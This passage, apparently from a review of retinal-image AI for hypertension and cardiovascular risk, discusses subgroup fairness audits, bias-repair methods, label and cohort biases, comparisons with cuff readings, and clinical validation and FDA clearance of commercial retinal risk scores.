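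A clinic could easily check a hypertension model before using it somewhere new, because it already knows its patients' ages. Staff could run an age network, trained on the same photographs as the hypertension model, on a few hundred local pictures and compare the estimates with the true ages. A large error would be a warning that the cameras or patients differ too much from the training data. A small error would be weaker evidence that the hypertension model will work, since the signs of high blood pressure are fainter than those of age and could be lost while the age estimates stay accurate.

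## Subgroup audits: whom the models serve worse

A model with a reasonable average score can still work badly for some people in its population. In a subgroup audit, researchers divide the test set by a characteristic such as age, sex or clinic and score the finished model separately on each part. Alloula and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of a hypertension model, in UK Biobank, and also tested whether standard methods could close the performance gaps they found.

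### Measures of fairness that can conflict

Audits use several measures. The AUC gap is the AUC of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served. The recall gap is the same difference in recall, the share of people with hypertension whom the model flags. A large recall gap means the model misses a much larger share of cases in one group than in another. Worst-group performance is the worst-served group's score, which matters because a gap can close without that score improving. Calibration by group compares predicted probabilities with outcomes within each group. Among people with a score of 0.8, about 80% should have hypertension, whether they are 45 or 75.

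A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a model scores everyone either 0.8 or 0.2 and flags the people with 0.8. The table shows invented results for 100 younger and 100 older people.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 20, of whom 16 have hypertension | 80, of whom 64 have hypertension |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 80, of whom 16 have hypertension | 20, of whom 4 have hypertension |
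| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUC (ties count as half) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 50% (16 of 32) | 94% (64 of 68) |
| False alarms among people without hypertension | 6% (4 of 68) | 50% (16 of 32) |

The model misses half of the younger people with hypertension and wrongly flags half of the older people without it, even though it is perfectly calibrated and has the same accuracy and AUC in both groups.

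When hypertension is more common in one group than in another, a model can't have the same precision, recall and false alarm rate in both unless it makes no false alarms, because precision depends on how common the condition is as well as on recall and the false alarm rate. Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most. When a flagged photograph leads only to a cuff reading, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm.

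In audits of other eye models, the size of the gap between groups also depends on the measure. *OphMAE* (2026) compares a new foundation model for the eye with RETFound. AUC and accuracy were usually nearly equal between men and women and between ethnic groups, but recall and precision often differed a good deal. The largest gaps were between age groups, and neither model was fairer on every disease and measure.

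Some researchers combine the gaps into a single number. The equity-scaled AUC is a model's overall AUC divided by one plus the sum of the differences between that AUC and each group's. *GlaucomaMarker* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma, uses this measure for three models. The scores were again lowest when people were grouped by age, between 0.622 and 0.717. The measure makes models easy to rank, but it doesn't show which group is worse off.

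Models that estimate a quantity have a similar problem, because their errors differ in direction as well as size. Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues, in *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models*, adapted RETFound to estimate age in UK Biobank. When the model used scans of the retina's layers, its mean absolute error (MAE) was 4.11 years for women and 4.67 for men, but it did not systematically make one sex look older than the other. Between ethnic groups, the errors were about the same size but differed significantly in direction. A blood pressure model with the same difference in direction would overestimate pressure in one group, and comparing the MAE between groups would not reveal it.

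### An audit of 80,966 photographs

Alloula and colleagues used photographs of the right eyes of 78,346 people. They trained Inception-v3, the design Google had used, three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The overall AUC was 0.71, and the accuracy was 73%, no better than calling everyone hypertensive would achieve.

The table shows the worst group and the gap between the best and worst groups for several characteristics.

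| Characteristic | Lowest AUC | Gap in AUC | Lowest recall | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.643 | 0.328 |
| Assessment centre | 0.642 | 0.104 | 0.775 | 0.149 |
| Alcohol consumption | 0.670 | 0.067 | 0.756 | 0.124 |
| Sex | 0.676 | 0.033 | 0.794 | 0.068 |
| Body mass index | 0.677 | 0.033 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| Self-reported ethnicity | 0.693 | 0.029 | 0.730 | 0.106 |
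| Deprivation | 0.698 | 0.015 | 0.821 | 0.019 |

The model had its lowest AUC (0.55, little better than guessing) but its highest accuracy (83%) in people over 70. Accuracy was high because about 85% of them had hypertension and the model flagged nearly everybody. It flagged 97% of those with the condition and 96% of those without it, so a positive result barely changed the probability that a person had it.

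People in their forties had the opposite problem. The model ranked them fairly well but found only 64% of those with hypertension, which accounts for the gap of nearly 33 points in recall. The age band the model serves worst therefore depends on the measure. If the purpose is to find people who don't know they have hypertension, missing cases among people in their forties is the more serious failure, because people over 70 are more likely to have regular blood pressure checks.

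The AUC of 0.55 for people over 70 is also the least certain. They supplied only 2.5% of the photographs, so the test set had about 200 from this group, of which about 30 came from people without hypertension. With so few, the AUC is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction. A weaker signal at older ages would fit other evidence, such as the low R² that Gerrits and colleagues found in Qataris aged 50 and over.

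A subgroup audit needs more than the AUC. The AUC was similar across ethnic groups, with a gap of under 0.03, but recall was about 11 points lower in the worst-served group than in the best-served.

Age can dominate the prediction of hypertension. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* (Ihenetu, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2026) audited a model that the health service in north-west London commissioned to find undiagnosed hypertension. The model uses sociodemographic and census data, not photographs. It flagged 96.2% of people aged 70 to 79 but only 17 of the 485,253 people in their thirties, although doctors diagnosed hypertension in 1,288 people in the younger group during the following year. The model's AUC was 0.67, hardly better than the 0.66 of a simple regression on age group, gender, ethnicity and deprivation.

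### One assessment centre

Alloula and colleagues found that AUC ranged from 0.642 at the worst of six centres, which they call centre f, to 0.746 at the best. The gap surprised them because UK Biobank staff followed the same protocol and used the same type of camera at every centre. They tested several possible reasons for it.

If the gap arose only because centre f photographed older people, it should disappear among people of the same age. The table compares the centres within each age band, using Alloula and colleagues' published results.

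| Age band | AUC, centre f | AUC, other five centres | False alarms, centre f | False alarms, other five centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forties | 0.619 | 0.684 to 0.740 | 63% | 27% to 37% |
| Fifties | 0.621 | 0.687 to 0.717 | 73% | 47% to 53% |
| Sixties | 0.638 | 0.638 to 0.729 | 86% | 59% to 76% |
| Over 70 | 0.550 | – | 96% | – |

Age does not explain centre f's lower AUC among people in their forties and fifties. Among people in their sixties the evidence is weaker, because another centre had an AUC as low as centre f's. False alarms were more common at centre f in every age band, so the model's scores there were too high as well as poorly ordered. As a result, centre f had the lowest AUC of any centre but the highest recall, about 92%.

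The gap remained among people of the same sex and among photographs that software graded as similar in quality. At centre f, 76% of people had hypertension, within the range of 69% to 80% across the centres. Group size did not explain the gap either, because each centre contributed a similar number of photographs.

Alloula and colleagues then checked whether the network had memorised the training photographs from centre f without learning anything that carried over to new people. The gap between centres was 0.104 on the test photographs, about 0.03 wider than on the training photographs, so memorisation explains less than a third of it.

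Just before its final layer, the network summarises each photograph as a list of numbers, and the lists for centre f differed from those for the other centres. The photographs from centre f were therefore unusual in some way, but the comparison does not show how, or whether this affected the predictions.

Everyone over 70 in Alloula and colleagues' results was photographed at centre f, so the age band and the centre with the worst results include some of the same people. The AUC of 0.55 may be due as much to the centre as to age. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, and some returned for repeat visits several years later. If centre f handled those visits, its photographs and cuff readings would be more recent than the others, and staff or camera settings might have changed. The team does not discuss this possibility, and it is only a guess because the centres are anonymised.

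The labels, rather than the photographs, could explain the lower scores at centre f. If cuff readings were noisier there, any model would score worse. Researchers could check this by predicting hypertension at each centre from age and body mass index alone. If this model also did worse at centre f, the photographs would be an unlikely cause.

### Repairing the gaps

Alloula and colleagues tried to close the gaps with standard repair methods. Three of them change how the network learns from each group:

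- Resampling shows the network photographs from small groups more often, so that every group appears equally in training.
- Worst-group training tracks the error in each group and gives the most weight to the group with the largest.
- Separate output layers let all groups share most of the network, while each group has its own final layer to turn the shared features into a prediction.

Two other methods are meant to keep information about a person's group out of the part of the network that predicts hypertension. In adversarial training, a second network learns to identify the group from the main network's features, and training penalises the main network when the second network succeeds. Disentangling separates features that indicate the group from features that indicate hypertension.

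Weight averaging combines the network's weights from many points in training, which tends to make the result less dependent on quirks of the training data. It needs no information about groups. Group thresholds keep the same network but use a different cut-off for each group after training.

| Repair | Worst age band, AUC | Gap between age bands | Worst centre, AUC | Gap between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
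| None | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Resampling | 0.497 | 0.185 | 0.645 | 0.098 |
| Worst-group training | 0.472 | 0.147 | 0.637 | 0.105 |
| Separate output layers | 0.602 | 0.101 | 0.646 | 0.106 |
| Adversarial training | 0.521 | 0.107 | 0.584 | 0.089 |
| Disentangling | 0.507 | 0.174 | 0.626 | 0.097 |
| Weight averaging | 0.571 | 0.130 | 0.650 | 0.095 |
| Weight averaging with resampling | 0.496 | 0.191 | 0.641 | 0.097 |
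| Group thresholds | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.104 |

Separate output layers helped most with age. They raised the lowest AUC of any age band from 0.55 to 0.60 and the lowest recall from 64% to 74%, but slightly worsened overall performance. The AUC gain is about as large as the variation between the original model's three training runs, so it may not be reliable.

Worst-group training is meant to help the group a model serves worst, but it left the worst age band with an AUC below chance. A likely reason is that the method weights groups by training error, while the audit measures AUC. Error tends to be largest in groups where about half the people have hypertension, because those cases are hardest to predict. The method would then give the most weight to people in their forties, about 60% of whom had hypertension, and little weight to people over 70.

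No method repaired the model's performance at centre f, and the best, weight averaging, raised its AUC by only 0.008. Setting a separate threshold for each group could not have raised it, because a new cut-off does not change the order of the scores within a group. The best cut-offs ranged from 0.50 to 0.73, which shows how differently the model behaved across groups. But using a separate cut-off for each centre nearly doubled the gap in accuracy, from 0.061 to 0.118.

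Adversarial training left the narrowest gap between centres, but this is a poor result because the accuracy lost at the best centre did not help the worst. AUC fell from 0.642 to 0.584 at the worst centre and further, from 0.746 to 0.673, at the best. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this problem levelling down, which means making groups more equal by lowering performance in those that were better off.

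In the invented example with two age groups, a designer could close the recall gap by flagging only some of the older people with a score of 0.8, which would lower the older group's recall to the younger group's 50%. The model would then miss 30 more older people with hypertension without finding any more younger people who have it.

### Choosing which groups to repair

If a model performs worse for one group than another, those groups are not necessarily the right ones to use when correcting the bias. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* by building a known bias into four datasets of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of faces and online comments. They did not test it on retinal images.

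In the X-ray version, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers chose training images so that pacemakers usually appeared alongside fluid, although the two were unrelated in the test images. The pattern held for 95% of the training images from one sex and 80% of those from the other. A network that used pacemakers as a shortcut would therefore perform differently for men and women, even though sex was not the cause.

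The team then trained 306 models, using four repair methods and many ways of dividing people into groups. Grouping by the characteristic that showed the gap, the obvious choice, made overall performance worse than no repair in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the shortcut and the diagnosis together worked much better. For the two methods that reweight the training data, the accuracy of the worse-off group, averaged over the four datasets, was 0.705 without repair, 0.694 after grouping by the characteristic that showed the gap, and 0.779 after grouping by the shortcut and the diagnosis.

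Reweighting helps only if it makes the training data more like the unbiased data. In the X-ray example the sexes were already balanced, so balancing them again did not weaken the link between pacemakers and fluid. This may also explain why resampling did almost nothing for centre f, since the UK Biobank centres were already similar in size. Alloula and colleagues conclude that when the cause of a gap is unknown, it may be better not to attempt a repair. Their experiments cover only one kind of bias, a misleading correlation that they created themselves, and centre f may have a different problem.

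Two of their other findings would be useful for retinal models. Splitting groups more finely did no harm, so researchers unsure about age bands or ethnic categories can use narrow ones. The reweighting methods still worked better than leaving the model unrepaired when some of the group labels were wrong.

Another possible remedy is to collect more photographs of the people the model serves badly. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the age mix of the training data matters. One of their tasks was diabetic retinopathy in mBRSET, the Brazilian handheld photographs. They trained models on equal numbers of photographs from people under 60, people aged 60 and over, or a mixture of the two.

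The best ages to train on changed with the amount of data. With 100 photographs of retinopathy, RETFound-Green, a smaller relative of RETFound, did better after training on younger people than on older people. With 400, it did better after training on older people, with an average precision of 0.828, almost the same as the 0.827 from mixed ages. On chest X-rays, two models shifted in opposite directions as the data grew.

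This evidence is indirect because it concerns diabetic retinopathy, which is visible in the photograph and was about equally common in the two age groups. Hypertension leaves fainter signs and is much more common in older people. Still, the results don't support a simple rule that adding older people to the training data will close an age gap.

### Labels that miss people

An audit treats the labels as the truth, so it will be wrong if the labels are wrong more often in one group than in another. This is especially a problem for hypertension because many people have it without a diagnosis and are counted as healthy when a model is trained on medical records.

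Missed diagnoses of high blood pressure vary by age and sex. In England, among people aged 16 to 24 with high blood pressure, 66% of the men and 26% of the women had no diagnosis. Among those aged 75 and over, the shares were 17% for men and 21% for women. These figures come from the Office for National Statistics' *Risk factors for undiagnosed high blood pressure in England* (2023), which BBC News covered in *Hidden high blood pressure in young people revealed*.

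Suppose 100 men aged 25 to 34 have hypertension. According to the same figures, 55 of them are undiagnosed, so the records show only 45. If a model flags 30 of those 45 and 22 of the other 55 (invented numbers), an audit based on the records would report a recall of 67%, when the true recall is 52%. The audit would also count the 22 undiagnosed men as false alarms, so the model would look less accurate because it found people screening is meant to find.

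Ihenetu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in London. They counted people as free of hypertension only if a doctor had measured their blood pressure during the year without diagnosing it. This left out 81% of the 1.8 million people, most of them young or middle-aged. When the team instead counted everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the share of healthy people whom the same model classified correctly rose by 17 percentage points.

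Cuff readings catch many people with undiagnosed hypertension, so the UK Biobank labels are better in this respect than labels from doctors' notes, such as those in the Saudi study.

People in research cohorts also differ from the general population. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, report that 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited to join UK Biobank took part. Participants were less likely to smoke or be obese than the general population, and had fewer health conditions. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 4.4% of participants described their health as poor, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population in the census.

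The hypertension audit found a small gap between levels of deprivation, but people from deprived areas who volunteer for a long health study are probably healthier than their neighbours, so the model may do worse among those who did not join. Researchers can give more weight to participants who resemble the people missing from the cohort. In the census comparison, this removed about four fifths of the difference in average self-rated health.

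Weighting can also change conclusions. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes research in which volunteering had distorted nearly all the associations tested between demographic variables in UK Biobank. Some of these associations reversed direction after weighting. A subgroup audit could use the same weights, but it would still lack photographs of people who never took part.

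### What counts as a normal retina

Interpreting vessel measurements requires a range of normal values, which may differ between ethnic groups. Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, calculated ranges from 6,843 UK Biobank participants with no recorded disease. Venules near the optic disc averaged 158 pixels across in Black participants and 149 in White participants. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the two groups' measurements overlap a great deal.

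A difference of this size could still bias a model's predictions. In the pooled surveys, arterioles were only about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations narrower for every extra 10 mmHg of blood pressure. If a model learns normal vessel widths mostly from White participants, a difference between groups could outweigh the effect of blood pressure. The comparison is loose because one figure is for venules and the other is for arterioles.

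Part of the difference is probably due to age, since the Black participants were about six years younger on average and vessels narrow with age. The abstract describes ethnicity as the strongest influence on the measurements, but in the paper's regression results the strongest influence is age. Vessel density was almost one standard deviation lower in people in their sixties than in people in their forties, while the difference between Asian and White participants was about a tenth as large.

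The normal ranges are also uncertain for the groups that need them most. Of the 6,843 people, 91.1% were White, 164 were Black and 35 were Chinese. People counted as "healthy" if they had no recorded diagnosis, so the sample probably includes some with undiagnosed hypertension. If these people are more common in one ethnic group, that group's normal range will include more of the damage it is supposed to help detect.

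### Ethnicity in the image

A network can infer ethnicity from a retinal photograph, so leaving ethnicity out of a model's inputs does not keep the model from learning it. In a 2017 study by Poplin and colleagues, agreement between predicted and self-reported ethnicity had a kappa of 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

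Pigment is the obvious explanation for how a network could predict race from a photograph of the retina, since the back of the eye is usually darker in people with darker skin. In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing colour would remove the information about race. They used 4,095 photographs of 245 premature babies whose parents had described them as Black or White. They used software to reduce each photograph to a grey map of the blood vessels, then trained networks to predict race from the photographs or from the maps.

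The AUC, calculated per baby, was 1.000 from the colour photographs and 0.995 from the vessel maps. When the team thinned every vessel to a line one pixel wide to remove differences in width, the AUC was still 0.990. The test set had only 70 babies, but a second researcher repeated part of the experiment with the data split differently and got similar results.

Coyner and colleagues suggest that the vessels themselves may differ between Black and White babies, or that the software may trace them differently in darker eyes. They favour the second explanation because 93% of the babies in the software's training data were White and it marked more vessels in lighter eyes. Either way, a hypertension model that uses only vessel tracings, such as the one by Dai and colleagues, could detect ethnicity.

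*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks recognised self-reported race in several kinds of medical image other than retinal photographs, and that no single feature of the images explained it. In *Predicting Systemic Health Features from Retinal Fundus Images*, networks trained on 1,277 photographs predicted ethnicity and the use of two types of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and ARBs. Some treatment guidelines recommend different first drugs for Black patients, so a network could predict the drug partly by recognising ethnicity.

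A network can infer ethnicity, but this does not prove that a hypertension model uses it. If it does, ethnicity would act as a proxy, as age does. Where hypertension is more common in one ethnic group, the model could raise the score of everyone in that group. This would help calibration and find more cases in that group, but also cause more false alarms. The London model, whose inputs include ethnicity, shows this pattern. Compared with Asian patients of similar age, sex and deprivation, Black patients were more likely to be flagged, whether or not they had hypertension, and White patients had fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

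Researchers could look for the same effect in a retinal model by comparing the scores of people without hypertension across ethnic groups, after matching them for age, sex and measured blood pressure. If one group still had higher scores, the model would be responding to something other than current pressure. That could be ethnicity, a camera that handles dark retinas differently, or past high blood pressure, and the test would not show which.

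Ethnicity is also a crude proxy for the retinal pigment that a camera records. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) measure pigment directly in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*. Their software masks the vessels and the optic disc, averages the colour of the remaining retina and converts it into a single score. Among 44,320 people in UK Biobank, the score was strongly related to ethnicity, but the groups overlapped too much to identify a person's ethnicity from their score.

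Rajesh and colleagues propose reporting a model's performance across the range of pigment scores, as some audits of face recognition do across skin tones. For hypertension, this could separate two kinds of cause for a gap between ethnic groups. If accuracy falls as pigment increases within each group, the likely cause is the contrast between vessels and background. If accuracy differs between groups at the same pigment level, the cause is more likely to be the labels, the vessels or the people's health. Scores from different cameras are not yet directly comparable, and the score's quality filter rejected every photograph from about a third of participants.

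A subgroup audit needs enough people in each group. Nielsen and colleagues had 118 Black and 115 Asian participants in their UK Biobank test set, and the Kenyan test of hypertension models had 301 people in all. If half of a group of 118 had hypertension, an AUC of 0.71 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.09, too wide to detect gaps of the size that Alloula and colleagues found between ethnic groups. Few datasets record the social characteristics that might also matter. *Behind the Paper*, a post about mBRSET, explains that the dataset includes education and insurance status so that researchers can check for bias by social position.

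## Studies in clinics, and the comparison with a cuff

Whether a model helps patients depends partly on its accuracy. It also depends on whether someone takes a cuff reading after a positive result, and whether people with a negative result skip their next blood pressure check.

### One thousand people

Suppose a clinic photographs the retinas of 1,000 people, and Pushpanathan and colleagues' model performs as well on them as it did in its internal test. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is then 0.593, and its specificity, the share of people without hypertension who get a negative result, is 0.80. The table shows the expected results if 30% or 10% of the 1,000 people have hypertension.

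| | 30% have hypertension | 10% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 300 | 100 |
| Found | 178 | 59 |
| Missed | 122 | 41 |
| Falsely flagged | 140 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are right | 56% | 25% |
| Chance of hypertension after a negative result | 18% | 5% |

In the group where 10% have hypertension, which might be a young workforce, only about one in four positive results is correct. Of the negative results, 95% are correct, but the clinic would be right about 90% of people if it took no photographs and told everyone they did not have hypertension. In the 30% group, a person with a negative result still has nearly a one in five chance of having hypertension.

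Many of the 178 people found would already know they have hypertension. WHO's estimates imply that 43% of people with hypertension are unaware of it, so a sensible clinic would first ask people whether they have been diagnosed. In the 30% group, that would leave 829 people to photograph, 129 of them with undiagnosed hypertension. The model would find about 76 of the 129 and falsely flag 140 others, so 35% of its flags would be correct. Even 76 is probably too high, because the model was worse at recognising untreated hypertension than hypertension in general.

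### A cuff for everyone in the room

The clinic could instead measure the blood pressure of everyone it photographs, though a cuff reading is also fallible. One reading would detect about 72% of people whose usual systolic pressure is at least 140 mmHg and correctly give a normal result to about 87% of the others. These estimates assume the spread of usual pressures and the noise in single readings that the UK Biobank data suggest for untreated people.

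| Of 829 people with no diagnosis, 129 with hypertension | Photograph | One cuff reading |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 76 | 93 |
| Missed | 53 | 36 |
| Falsely flagged | 140 | 91 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 51% |

The comparison is rough, because the figures for the cuff refer to usual pressure and those for the photograph refer to labels based on a single visit, medical history and treatment. It also favours the photograph, because anyone flagged then needs a cuff reading, and someone with hypertension is diagnosed only if both tests detect it. If the cuff detects 72% of the 76 people with hypertension whom the photograph flagged, that leaves about 55, or slightly more if the model tends to flag people with higher pressures. Both routes still need a reading on a second day.

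The photograph doesn't necessarily save time either. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), which describes a US trial of retinal software, puts retinal imaging at about five minutes. If a cuff check also takes five minutes, measuring all 829 people takes 69 hours. Photographing them takes just as long, and cuff checks for the 216 people flagged add another 18 hours. In *Real-world feasibility, accuracy and acceptability of automated retinal photography*, a 2025 study in Australian general practices, the typical session with an automated camera took 1 minute 47 seconds. At that speed, photographing everyone and then checking those flagged would take about 43 hours, but it would still find fewer people with hypertension.

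Opticians are an obvious place to compare retinal photographs with cuff readings, since many already own a camera and see customers who rarely visit a doctor. The American trial ran at ten eye care and primary care sites, where staff recorded each participant's blood pressure at the same visit as the photograph. Eye clinics can therefore take cuff readings, at least when a sponsor pays. In ordinary practice, an optician may have no spare staff, no payment for the check and no agreed way to refer customers to a doctor. Customers whose photographs suggest hypertension would need the same referral, followed by a cuff reading.

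WHO's figures imply that about 41% of people with a diagnosis have their blood pressure under control. If everyone followed up and treatment succeeded at that rate, about 38 people would get their blood pressure under control after the cuff check, and about 22 after the photograph followed by a cuff. These numbers would depend heavily on the customers' ages and on how many acted on the advice.

### Where a photograph could still add something

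The objection that a cuff can measure blood pressure directly is weaker when the photograph is already on file and the person has gone home. A health service with 1,000 stored photographs, from a group in which 30% have hypertension, could invite only the 318 people whom the model flags. About 56% of them would have hypertension, nearly twice the proportion among people invited at random. But the service could also choose whom to invite from their ages and past blood pressure readings, and in the Saudi study age and sex alone did about as well as the photograph. The evidence for this use consists of accuracy figures, and a proper test would compare invitations based on photographs with invitations based on medical records.

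The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the same idea for other images. In a letter to the company HeartLung, the agency (FDA, 2025) cleared software that measures calcium deposits and other features in chest scans taken for other reasons. The case for reusing those scans is stronger than the case for using retinal photographs to predict hypertension, because no cheap test in a doctor's office measures calcium in the heart's arteries.

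Retinal photography might also reach people who never see a doctor, but the clinic studies provide little evidence about them. The Australian researchers recruited people who were already patients of two general practices. In the United States, some vision insurance plans don't cover retinal imaging, and clinics may charge for it, which would put off some of the people it is supposed to reach.

Retinal photographs would be most valuable for detecting masked hypertension, which a clinic cuff misses by definition. But the large studies of blood pressure prediction used clinic readings, so they can't show whether photographs detect it.

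The remaining possibility is that the retina carries information about a person's risk of heart attack and stroke beyond what blood pressure explains. Companies have put most of their effort into this.

### Reti-CVD in UK Biobank

Mediwhale, a South Korean company, developed a score called Reti-CVD and sells it as Dr Noon CVD. The underlying network was trained on retinal photographs paired with heart scans to predict whether a scan showed calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of the fatty build-up that causes heart attacks.

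Tseng, Rim and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Mediwhale, tested the score on 48,260 people in UK Biobank with no history of cardiovascular disease in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*. They compared it with QRISK3, the calculator that British doctors use to estimate ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors. The test was external, since the training photographs came from other cameras. But the team used the same people to choose the cut-offs between low, moderate and high risk, to make the event rates in the low and moderate groups resemble those in QRISK3's lowest bands.

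The table shows the share of each group who had a heart attack, stroke or similar event over about 11 years. The bottom row combines the three highest QRISK3 bands in the published results.

| Group | People | Had an event | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reti-CVD low | 19,304 | 2.8% | 20% |
| Reti-CVD moderate | 26,543 | 7.2% | 69% |
| Reti-CVD high | 2,413 | 13.3% | 12% |
| QRISK3 of 10% or more | 7,192 | 13.4% | 35% |

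The photograph clearly separates people by risk. But British guidelines recommend treatment from a QRISK3 of 10%, and treating at that threshold would cover three times as many people as the high Reti-CVD group, with the same event rate. Age and sex probably explain much of the separation by photograph. People in the low group were 51 years old on average and 66% were women, compared with 64 years and 31% in the high group.

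Tseng and colleagues therefore tested whether the photograph adds anything to QRISK3. After adjustment for QRISK3, the rate of events was 1.41 times as high for each step up in Reti-CVD group (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.52). They adjusted by sorting people into five wide QRISK3 bands, so differences in age within a band could explain part of this increase. Adding the photograph only slightly improved the ranking of people by risk. The C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, rose by 0.013 to 0.023 in the three subgroups tested.

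One of these subgroups was 11,966 people with stage 1 hypertension (a clinic reading from 140/90 to 159/99 mmHg) who took no blood pressure tablets. Doctors in Britain use a QRISK3 of 10% to decide whether to offer such patients drugs, so the decision is hard for people just below that threshold. Among those with a QRISK3 of 7.5% to 10% and a high Reti-CVD score, 11.5% had an event within ten years. That rate is above the threshold, but its confidence interval runs from 7.4% to 17.8%, so their true risk may be below it.

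High Reti-CVD scores are also uncommon among borderline patients. Of the 5,696 people in the borderline band who were not taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), 518, or 9%, had a high score. Photographing every borderline patient might therefore change treatment for about one in eleven. The stage 1 patients had all had a cuff reading already, so the photograph would help to decide on treatment for their hypertension but would not have detected it.

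### Clinic studies in Australia and the United States

Reti-CVD's validation used photographs that UK Biobank had collected years earlier. In the Australian study, researchers installed an automated camera in two general practices in Victoria and tested a different score on 361 patients aged 45 to 70. The researchers call it a pragmatic trial, but it had no comparison group because every participant was photographed. The main question was how well the retinal score agreed with the WHO score, a ten-year risk estimate based on factors such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure.

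The camera worked well enough for routine use. It produced a usable photograph of at least one eye for 339 people (93.9%), although about a third of participants needed more than one attempt. Most participants (92.5%) and most doctors (87.5%) were satisfied with the system. The doctors' percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been only eight doctors. Three quarters of them still preferred the risk score that uses a blood test, and the barrier they mentioned most often was cost.

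Agreement was weaker, with a correlation of 0.526 between the two scores. The table sorts the 339 people by the risk category each score gave them.

| Retinal score | WHO score low | WHO score moderate | WHO score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 188 | 41 | 11 |
| Moderate | 37 | 19 | 14 |
| High | 9 | 12 | 8 |

The scores agreed for 63.4% of people, but a rule that put everyone in the low category would have agreed with the WHO score for 69%. The kappa, calculated from the table, is about 0.20, so agreement was not much better than chance. Of the 33 people with a high WHO score, only 8 had a high score from the photograph, and 11 had a low one. The researchers found that the photograph score tended to underestimate risk in older men who smoked and had diabetes, who are among the people with most to gain from treatment.

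Disagreement with the WHO score would matter less if the photograph predicted heart attacks and strokes better. The researchers could not test that in the clinics, because nobody had followed the patients for long enough. They instead used data from 27,595 people in UK Biobank, where the retinal score predicted events over ten years with an AUC of 0.672 (0.658 to 0.686), against 0.693 (0.680 to 0.707) for the WHO score. They call the two comparable. But they had developed the retinal score on UK Biobank data, and the clinics used a different camera, so the 0.672 may not hold for the Australian patients. Neither score did well, since 59% of all the events occurred in people the retinal score had put in its low category, and 52% in people the WHO score had put in its low category.

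The American trial reported much closer agreement. It tested CLAiR, software from the company Toku, on 874 people aged 40 to 75 who had no known heart disease and took no cholesterol-lowering drugs. It compared the results with those of the usual American risk calculator, using a ten-year risk of 7.5% as the cut-off. CLAiR detected 91.1% of people above the cut-off and gave a negative result to 86.2% of those below it. Toku funded the trial, and its chief health officer, Michael McConnell, led it.

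| | Australian general practices | Toku's American trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 361 | 874 |
| Standard | WHO score moderate or high | Calculated risk of 7.5% or more |
| Usable images | 93.9% of people | 94% of images |
| Sensitivity | 50% (53 of 105) | 91.1% |
| Specificity | 80% (188 of 234) | 86.2% |

One possible reason for the gap is age. The American calculator depends so heavily on age that many men in their late sixties exceed 7.5% even with good blood pressure and cholesterol, while few women in their forties do. A model that uses a person's age can therefore match many of the calculator's results. *Development and validation of a deep-learning model* describes a model with the same target that combines retinal images with limited demographic data. If CLAiR does the same, some of its agreement with the calculator comes from inputs they share. Comparing it with a model that uses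 only demographic data would show how much the photograph contributes.

Toku's trial also shows only that CLAiR can reproduce the calculator's classification, not that the people CLAiR flagged went on to have more heart attacks or that flagging them led to treatment.

### What the FDA cleared in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Mediwhale (2026) announced its first FDA 510(k) clearance, for what it called retinal-AI cardiovascular risk assessment software. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, identifies the product as Dr Noon CVD and says it estimates the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, meaning heart attacks, strokes and related illness caused by fatty build-up in the arteries. The clearance does not cover diagnosing hypertension.

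A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, as the agency explains in its letter to HeartLung. This is a lower standard than proof that patients do better. Yesil makes the same point and adds that doctors still have to find out whether automated scores lead to fewer heart attacks.

The FDA cleared Dr Noon CVD under 510(k). In February 2026, Glance (2026), a newsletter for eye care professionals, had expected it to need a De Novo authorisation, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Clearance under 510(k) implies that the FDA accepted an existing device as comparable. This makes it harder to assess Yesil's description of Dr Noon CVD as the first retinal AI tool with US approval for predicting this risk, although the comparable device may not have used retinal images.

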